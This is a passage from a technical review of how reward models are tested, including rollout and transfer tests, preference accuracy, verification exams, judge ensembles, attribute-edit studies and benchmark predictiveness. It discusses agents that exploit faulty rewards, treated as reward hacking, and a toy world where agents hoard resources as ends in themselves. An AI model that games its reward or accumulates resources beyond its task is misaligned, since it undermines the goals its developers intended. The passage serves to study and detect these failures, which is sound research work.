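| Adversarial, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two adversarial models look as good as the true reward when judged by the policies trained alongside them. But new policies trained on the finished models did about as badly as policies trained on Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to be wrong. The researchers suggest that the adversarial models gave reasonable rewards for the steps the original policy took, but not for the different steps an untrained policy takes.

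A small change to the log world shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model matches the true reward except that it gives 1 for waiting with no logs. An agent that already gathers at once never takes that step, so the reward model matches the true reward everywhere in that agent's recordings. A new agent trained on this reward model starts out acting more or less at random and soon waits with no logs. It can then learn to keep waiting, since waiting forever is worth 10 while gathering and cooking is worth 7.29.

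The results for Mirage show that the rollout test can find a fault that a distance misses. Mirage had looked perfect when the distance was measured on an expert's transitions. Training a policy on Mirage exposes the fault because the algorithm searches for whatever scores highest. But Gleave and colleagues warn that the rollout test, too, is predictive only for the transitions that occur during testing.

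The last column also shows how noisy the test can be. With the wall moved, policies trained on the preference model did better than those trained on the true reward. No policy can beat the best policy for the true reward, so unless the gap is due to chance, training on the true reward fell short of that best policy by at least 1.5 on average. A difference of that size between two reward models would be weak evidence that one is better.

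### More practice for one agent, worse results for the next

McKinney and colleagues studied this kind of failure in reward models fitted to preferences. They call the agent that generates behaviour for comparison the sampler, and a new agent trained on the frozen reward model the relearner. They argue that a developer who only needs a policy for the exact training environment can keep the sampler and discard the reward model, but the method has then learned a policy rather than a reward. A developer who wants to train a more capable agent later, or one with a different design, needs a reward model that can train an agent from scratch.

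Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The true reward increases with forward speed and decreases with effort. A program generated 2,000 noisy preferences between 50-step clips, following the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so mistaken assumptions about people can't explain the results. They varied the sampler's total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each amount of practice, they fitted ten reward models and trained five relearners on each.

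More practice raised the sampler's true return and lowered the relearners'. Judging by the sampler alone would have ranked the settings in the wrong order. McKinney and colleagues think the mix of clips caused this. With 8 million steps, the sampler ran well most of the time, so the comparisons were mostly between good clips, and the reward model had little information about how to get from bad running to good. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from bad running to good. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

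But in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to reach one corner, more practice did not noticeably harm the relearners, even though the reward model's distance from the true reward began to grow after 400,000 steps. The researchers suggest that in such a simple world the sampler either finds the best policy or fails completely, so a gradual decline is unlikely.

A second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided into an inside and an outside room, with a narrow gap in the wall between them. The agent earned reward for staying inside. Samplers rarely went outside, so the data barely determined the rewards there. When the reward model was a single neural network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and ended with a true return near zero. When the reward model averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers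 performed about the same in both cases.

Averaging helps because a single network sometimes gives a state outside the data a very high reward by accident. If the errors of five networks are independent, averaging reduces the typical error to 1/√5, or about 45%, of a single network's. But if all five networks reward holding logs, their average will too.

McKinney and colleagues caution that their worlds and true rewards were simple, and that failures in larger tasks may have other causes. However, Ibarz and colleagues had already seen similar failures with frozen reward models in Atari games.

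Failed rollouts can also help to repair a reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a faulty hand-written reward. They then collect preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, such as one already in use, and use them to fit a correction to the reward. They train a new policy on the corrected reward and repeat the process, so that any failures in the new rollouts inform the next correction.

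On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues needed substantially fewer preferences to train good policies this way than by learning a reward from scratch.

### Two measures from robot planning

Researchers who teach robots people's preferences often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as path length and ride smoothness. They simulate a user with known weights and score the robot's estimate of those weights. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) examines the two usual kinds of score.

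One kind compares the weights themselves. Alignment, for example, is the cosine of the angle between the estimated weights w′ and the true weights w:

alignment = (w′ · w) / (‖w′‖ × ‖w‖)

One kind of test compares weights and gives a score of 1 when they are in the same proportions. The other kind is a rollout test that uses a route planner in place of a learning agent. Its score, relative reward, is the user's reward for the robot's chosen path divided by the user's reward for the best path. If the rewards are negative, the fraction is inverted so that the best possible score is always 1.

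In their first example, a vehicle has to choose how tightly to turn. The user gives equal weight to a short path and a smooth one, and the two estimates are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions:

| Estimated weights | Alignment | Relative reward, first destination | Relative reward, second destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1 |

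Alignment can't distinguish between the estimates, although one produces a better path in each case. Relative reward can, but the ranking it gives reverses when the destination changes.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved that the user's loss of reward can be arbitrarily large whenever the alignment is below 1, even if it is very close to 1. A small change in the weights can make the planner switch to a completely different route, such as one on the other side of an obstacle. They also proved that an estimate with a relative reward of nearly 1 in a training task can score arbitrarily close to 0 in some other task.

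The log world contains an example of each. With the meal and the number of logs held as two features, the true weights are 10 and 0, and those of H(0.5) are 10 and 0.5. Their alignment is 0.9988, but the agent for H(0.5) never cooks. H(0.2) has a relative return of 1 when the agent can hold at most three logs and 0 when there is no limit. Alignment also depends on the units. If the second feature counts bundles of 100 logs, the weight in H(0.2) becomes 20 instead of 0.2, and the alignment drops from 0.9998 to 0.45 although the reward is the same.

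To test whether this happens outside chosen examples, Wilde and Alonso-Mora ran simulations on three planning problems. They drew 100 random sets of weights and used some as the user's weights and all of them as possible estimates. Repeating this 40 times gave 1,000 combinations of user and task. The table shows average Pearson correlations.

| Planning problem | Alignment and relative reward | Relative reward in training and in a test task |
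|---|---|---|
| Navigation near people | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Driving near another car | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| A robot arm serving drinks | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Individual correlations between training and test ranged from −0.57 to 1.00. Even in the drinks task, a good result in one setting sometimes came with bad results in another. Because the estimates were random rather than learned, the figures show how the measures behave over a broad range of errors, not how often published methods fail. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest testing in several tasks chosen deliberately to find failures.

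### Testing in a changed world

A transfer test uses the same reward model to train a new policy in a changed environment. The policy needs to be new because an old one can fail even if its reward was perfect. In PointMaze, a policy trained in the original maze runs into the wall once the wall is moved. Training a new policy in the altered maze tests the reward model rather than the route the old policy memorized.

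Testing in a different environment doesn't always make the test harder. In TwoGoals, policies trained on the reward model that had learned "no goal visible" earned almost as much true reward as policies trained on the true reward. Luo and colleagues also found that results depended on the arrangement of objects in a task where a robot arm had to stack a particular cube on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. Training with the reward model Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20% to 69% in one arrangement, but eliminated that failure in two others.

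*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used a transfer test to study what happens when an agent reaches states outside its data. The method learns from many agents who live in the same world but want different things. For example, if one commuter never uses a certain train line, other commuters' choices can still show what the line is like.

The method first fits all the agents' choice probabilities together, describing each agent as a different mixture of a few shared patterns. It then converts each pattern into a reward and combines these rewards in each agent's proportions. To rule out shaping, it assumes the average reward over the actions in each state is known, an assumption that works like economists' anchor action. If the assumption is wrong, the recovered reward contains shaping that may no longer cancel out when the transition probabilities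 change.

Tran and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards separately on states that an agent had visited and on states that only other agents had visited. They first put both rewards in the same standard form so that shaping doesn't distort the correlations. The table gives the results for unvisited states, with 128 agents and 500 decisions from each.

| World | Agents fitted together | Each agent fitted separately |
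|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Collecting objects in four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Choosing recommended items | 0.78 | 0.18 |

With only 100 decisions per agent on the highway, the correlations were 0.84 and −0.10, so the separately fitted rewards contained no useful information about unvisited states. More data closed most of the gap on the highway, where 10,000 decisions covered most situations. In the other two worlds a clear gap remained, because each agent kept avoiding the same places. "Unvisited" here excludes states that no agent visited, so the experiment provides no evidence about those.

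The transfer test used the recommendation world, a simulation in which users click on items and lose interest in a topic after five to eight clicks. The researchers made each user's favourite topic increasingly rare among the recommendations. They calculated the user's best choices under each recovered reward and expressed the true return of those choices as a percentage of the highest possible.

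IQ-Learn, which had the near-perfect correlation on Hopper, did well when the recommendations didn't change. So did behaviour cloning, which copies past choices without learning a reward. The methods' results differed as changes to the recommendations pushed users into states they hadn't visited before. For every additional 10% of time spent in such states, the true return fell by 17.1 percentage points for IQ-Learn and 17.6 for the separately fitted rewards. For the rewards fitted together, it rose by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 8.3, so there was no clear change.

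Tran and colleagues give two reasons for running this test only in the recommendation world and not in their other two, the highway and the four rooms. In those two, ordinary behaviour already covered everything that affected the reward, so plausible changes didn't push agents far enough outside the data. They also required approximate planning, so a low return could have come from the planner instead of the reward. The recommendation world has only 6,561 states, few enough to calculate the best policy exactly, which rules out training failure as an explanation for a low return.

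The test conditions favoured the method. In the recommendation world, the simulated users followed the kind of noisy optimal policy that the fitting method assumes. In all three worlds, the researchers built the true rewards from four features, which suits a method that looks for four shared patterns. Tran and colleagues say the method still needs to be tested on real behaviour.

### Changes that expose a resource error

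To find out whether a reward model values logs for their own sake, a tester has to choose a change that makes this error affect behaviour. The table shows the results of several changes for H(0.2), calculated for an agent that starts with no logs. Unless otherwise stated, there is room for three logs and the discount is 0.9.

| Change to the log world | Best possible true return | True return of the agent trained on H(0.2) |
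|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Room for five logs | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Room for six logs | 7.29 | 0 |
| A gas stove, which needs no logs | 10 | 10 |
| Cooking works on 15% of tries, and a failed try costs nothing | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| Cooking works on 15% of tries, and a failed try burns all the logs | 2.47 | 0 |
| Discount of 0.99 | 9.70 | 0 |

The gas stove makes the test weaker, even though it makes logs useless. It makes the meal available immediately, so the agent has less reason to start hoarding. Under the family H(c), the agent with a gas stove hoards only when c exceeds 0.41, compared with 0.37 in the original world.

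When cooking can fail, the error shows up in the agent's behaviour only if trying puts the logs at risk. If the agent keeps its logs after a failed attempt, it continues to collect 0.6 per step and loses nothing by trying. If a failed attempt burns the logs, then under H(0.2) keeping three logs forever is worth 6, while trying repeatedly is worth only 5.6. Under the true reward, trying is still the only way to get a meal.

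The changes that work let the agent hold more of the resource, let it collect the reward for the resource over a longer effective time, or make it lose the resource when it pursues the goal. An agent trained on P(3) cooks as intended in every row, so these changes don't cause false alarms for that harmless model.

The result for six logs depends on the model extrapolating in a straight line. If it instead gives any number of logs above three the same 0.6 per step, hoarding is worth 6 whatever the limit, and the agent still cooks. The tester can check this before training anything by scoring the wait action with four, five and six logs. If the scores level off at three logs, raising the limit won't expose the error, but a higher discount factor or the risk of burning the logs still will.

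## Testing when the true reward is unknown

A developer who fits a reward model to people's opinions of chatbot answers has no true reward to compare it with. They have to test it against something else, such as choices held out from the fitting, questions whose answers they are sure of, other reward models, or a benchmark with checked answers. Any of these can be wrong, and a reward model that is wrong in the same way will still pass.

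### Predicting held-out choices

When the true reward is unknown, a reward model is usually tested by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. The chosen answer is assumed to be the better one, so accuracy measures agreement with the people choosing, even where they are mistaken.

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers, wrongly choosing the longer answer in 20 and choosing correctly in the other 80. The true reward would agree with 80% of their choices, while a model that had learned the same bias toward longer answers would agree with 100%. Random mistakes do less harm because no model can learn to predict them. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would make the accuracy estimates more precise but would not remove the bias.

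Preference data does contain such leanings. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, which many open reward models learn from. When only one of the two answers was laid out as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. People may have good reasons to like lists, so these figures don't prove that they chose badly. But a held-out set from the same collection will have the same leanings, so a model gains accuracy on it by adopting them, whether or not they are justified.

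The formula that links rewards to choices can also be wrong. When people in the log world judge clips partly by what they lead to, they choose gathering the third log over waiting 71% of the time. With the true reward, the formula predicts 50%, which gives an average loss of 0.69 per comparison. With a model that rewards gathering logs as an end in itself, and so makes an agent hoard them, the formula predicts 71% and the loss is 0.60, so the wrong model does better on the held-out test.

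### A short exam with a guarantee

Held-out choices are a random sample of the comparisons people happened to make. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) instead looks for the smallest set of questions that can certify an agent, a test it likens to a driving test. The main assumptions behind its guarantee are that the agent acts optimally for some reward and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the tester also uses.

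Under these assumptions, every state gives the tester some inequalities. If one action is best under the true reward and another isn't, the agent's weights must also make the first action better. Many of these inequalities follow from others, so the tester can drop them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent crosses an island where the reward is 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for each water square. The tester needs only two questions, one to check that the agent would rather reach the goal than keep walking and one to check that it would rather walk on land than in water.

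The log world also needs only two questions. Let w be the weight on cooking and c the weight on each log held at each step, so the true weights are 10 and 0. With three logs, cooking now earns w + 3c. Waiting once and then cooking earns 3c + 0.9(w + 3c) = 0.9w + 5.7c. Cooking now is better if 0.1w is more than 2.7c, or w > 27c. The same calculation for the other states compares gathering now with waiting once first:

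| Logs held | Condition for the right action |
|---|---|
| 0 | w > −6.46c |
| 1 | w > 5.89c |
| 2 | w > 17c |
| 3 | w > 27c |

Any weights that meet the first and last conditions also meet the two in between. The exam can therefore consist of two choices:

1. With three logs, cook now or wait once and then cook?
2. With no logs, gather three and cook, or wait once and then do the same?

To test a reward model on these questions, the tester adds up the model's discounted scores along each path. In each pair in the table, the first figure is the total for acting at once and should be higher than the second.

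| Reward model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Result | Does its agent cook? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H(0.2) | 10.6 and 10.14 | 8.23 and 7.41 | Pass | Yes |
| H(0.5) | 11.5 and 11.85 | 9.64 and 8.68 | Fail | No |
| H(−2), which penalises logs | 4 and −2.4 | −2.12 and −1.91 | Fail | No |
| True reward, but 1 for waiting with one log | 10 and 9 | 7.29 and 6.56 | Pass | No |

The exam correctly judges every model whose reward is a weighted sum of the two features. The last model's reward is not such a sum. Its agent gathers one log and then waits forever, because waiting is worth 10 from that point and continuing to the meal is worth 8.1. Neither question includes a wait with one log, so the exam misses the fault. A neural network can have faults of this kind anywhere, and the guarantee covers the network only if the tester knows which features it uses.

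A pass also applies only to the world that produced the inequalities. H(0.2) passes here, but its agent would hoard if it had room for six logs. Brown and colleagues proved that a tester can certify an agent for every world with the same states and state-based reward by watching it in two specially built worlds. However, the tester must be able to build any world and see the agent's complete best policy in each one it builds.

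A more basic difficulty is that whoever writes the exam needs the true reward to work out the right answers. For people who can't write their reward down, Brown and colleagues first collect preferences and then turn them into an exam, so any mistakes in those preferences can carry over into the answer key. In a driving simulator with a simulated person, some exams classified every test reward correctly, and one of these needed only six questions out of 100 collected preferences. With real people's preferences, a pilot exam was 72% accurate. The drop could be due to inconsistent answers or to features that don't match what people care about.

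### Agreement among models

A developer can also train several reward models and trust the scores on which they agree. When models rank two answers differently, at least one of them is wrong. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports wide disagreement even among models that share a language model and a dataset of about 50,000 comparisons and differ only in their final scoring layers. The variance between their scores averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2. When a model scores one answer 2 points above another, it predicts that the higher-scoring answer will be preferred 88% of the time, compared with 50% when the scores are equal. Some of this spread may be harmless, because comparisons don't determine a model's zero point, and shifting all its scores by the same amount doesn't change how it ranks answers.

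Agreement among the models is much weaker evidence. Suppose each model's error has a part shared by all the models, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and an independent part of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The average of five models then has a typical error of 0.35, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.3. The tester can detect only the independent parts by comparing the models' scores, because the shared part shifts every score by the same amount.

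*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also for more accurate models.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found something similar for language models acting as judges, which read two answers and say which is better. On RewardBench, a widely used set of test comparisons, the errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among judges from Google's Gemini family. If n votes all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as precise as that of

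n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. For six judges and a correlation of 0.42, this comes to 1.9. The paper's own figure for its six leading judges is 1.88. Adding five open-weight judges, whose errors overlapped less with those of the leading six, raised it to 3.83. On a dataset of safety comparisons, the same addition raised it from 1.96 to 3.11.

These figures depend on the benchmark's labels. If a label is wrong, two judges who both get the comparison right are counted as sharing an error, so the true overlap may be smaller. Even so, eleven agreeing votes clearly provide less evidence than eleven independent ones would, and a judge from a different background adds more evidence than another of the same kind.

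Errors that reward models share matter more under training, because training favors answers that score highly. *Helping or Herding?* found that when one reward model picks the best of many answers, other models built from the same pretraining run also overrate that answer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that extra judges with related data and architectures add little information.

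Reward models sometimes share an error that comes from the pretrained language model they were built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama models favor words about agency, such as achievement and control, while those built on Google's Gemma favor words about communion, such as care and friendship. It traces this difference to the underlying language models. Ten reward models built on Llama could therefore agree on a preference that nobody expressed in the preference data.

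### Editing one attribute of an answer

A tester can change one thing in an answer and see how the score changes, instead of comparing models with each other. Correlating scores with an attribute doesn't show that the model rewards that attribute. For example, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and score for one reward model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, but longer answers may also be better. A correction for length bias raised the correlation to 0.44 when applied to data unlike the data it was based on.

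It is hard to change only one attribute of a text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews and found that it corrected typos without being asked. To measure how much this distorts comparisons, they added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, an attribute that should not affect the score. One such review began "It wsa great" and scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Someone who compared these two versions would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

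The remedy is to rewrite the review a second time, back to the original attribute, and compare the two rewritten versions. The second rewrite started with "It" again, had no typos and scored −5.6, so the measured effect was 0. Over many reviews, the effect measured with two rewrites stayed near 0 as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the error from using a single rewrite grew.

The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the score independently of the attribute. Spelling corrections fit the first assumption well. Length probably doesn't, because a rewriter that lengthens an answer tends to add facts and one that shortens it has to remove some. The two versions then still differ in content, even after repeated rewriting in both directions.

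Reber and colleagues used this method on several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than those estimated from simple averages. They conclude that much of the apparent bias towards length may come from how people had measured it. One model, designed partly to correct another's length bias, had improved less than it seemed and may have started to penalise complexity.

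Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewrite to test five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each attribute, they took 100 questions and produced two answers to each that were meant to differ only in that attribute. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the results from four reward models trained on Skywork and three commercial language models used as judges.

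The reward models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with the majority of people in only 12.6%. Without the human verdicts, the preference for lists would have looked like a severe bias. The preference for longer answers was much weaker, at 60.1%, with a sampling error of about 5 points for 100 questions. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people in more than half the pairs.

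For flattery, the rate at which each group chose the flattering answer is more informative than the disagreement rate. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, so even a judge unaffected by flattery might disagree with them in about half the pairs. The reward models' disagreement rate of 40.6% is therefore not evidence of a bias. The commercial judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

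Some of the edits also changed the content. One sample answer lists three benefits of exercise in a short sentence. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, so a reader could reasonably prefer it for the extra information. Asking people to judge the same pairs partly solves this problem, since they see the added content too, but it again makes human judgment, including its mistakes, the standard.

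Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the attribute, added it to the losing answer, and trained the models further on these pairs. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 percentage points, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Training a model on pairs where only the losing answer has an attribute overcorrects when people like that attribute or the model did not overvalue it beforehand. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so that benchmark would not have revealed the original biases or the repair.

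Neither study edited money, power or other resources. The closest evidence concerns language models' own preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave language models 20 scenarios in which one starting point was, for example, 70% likely to end well and another only 20%. A value function described the preferences of more capable models better, meaning that these models valued starting points more consistently for what they led to. A developer who used such a model as a judge and treated its preferences as rewards could confuse means with ends, as the log world illustrates.

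An edit study could test directly whether a reward model gives credit for holding money. The tester would write two accounts of an assistant organising an event, with the same length, final balance and result, but in one the assistant would obtain its budget earlier than it needs to. If the reward model consistently scored that account higher, it would be giving credit for holding money.

### What benchmark scores predict

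Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. One such benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

Here, checked answers stand in for the true reward. The researchers verified every mathematics item by hand, and a program checked whether answers followed precise instructions. For factual accuracy, two language models labeled each item, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% on which the models disagreed. This removes mistakes made by only one model, but not those made by both.

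Benchmark scores predict performance well in one use of reward models, best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 answers, benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because picking the best of 16 answers is nearly the same task as picking the best of four, which is what the benchmark tests.

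Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train a policy from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with a standard algorithm called PPO. Before this training, the language model's average score on nine tasks was 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
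| Built on Tulu, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the first row, a 19-point range in benchmark scores made almost no difference to the policies. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores are in the last row, and the policies trained with them were among the weakest. The model with the top score improved the policy by only 0.4 points.

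The correlation, calculated from the published scores, is 0.72 over all 17 models but −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones. The benchmark can therefore screen out very bad reward models, but a developer who chose the top-scoring one would have done badly here. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation between the original RewardBench and training results among top models.

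The table may make training look safer than it is. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's training runs, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still get a good score. *R-Align* (2026) describes such a collapse. Two copies of the same policy were trained using different language-model judges, which had comparable scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on other tests one policy kept improving while the second got much worse.

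Two other recent papers report similar results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores broadly tracked reward model quality, but a higher score did not reliably lead to better chat performance after training. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks for individual users' preferences. Its own benchmark best predicted the ranking of trained policies, but the rank correlation was only 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for the other two.

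### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can also be right about what people want and still train a poor policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains one way this happens. During training, a language model writes several answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score above average. If all the answers it is likely to write get nearly the same score, it has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

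Reward variance is the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own answers. The time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is provably at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

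Their main experiment trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from a public dataset, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. The table shows the true reward and four of the six models, all on a common scale.

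| Reward model | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to Pythia's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Fitted to half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Fitted to dataset answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain, at 0.94.

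Six models is a very small sample, and the negative figure depends heavily on the one that Razin and colleagues built to make their point. They say the relationship can differ for other sets of models. High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

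When testing whether a reward model has captured the intended reward, slow training is a different problem from a wrong ranking. In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice, however small the gaps between its scores. Even in training, a less accurate model's early lead may not last, because the true reward levels off sooner with that model and can start to fall.

The two accuracy columns matter more for that question. The model fitted only to dataset answers was the most accurate of the five on the dataset and the least accurate on answers Pythia wrote, where it was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer can check for this by testing the reward model on new comparisons of answers from the policy it will train, and repeating the test as the policy changes.
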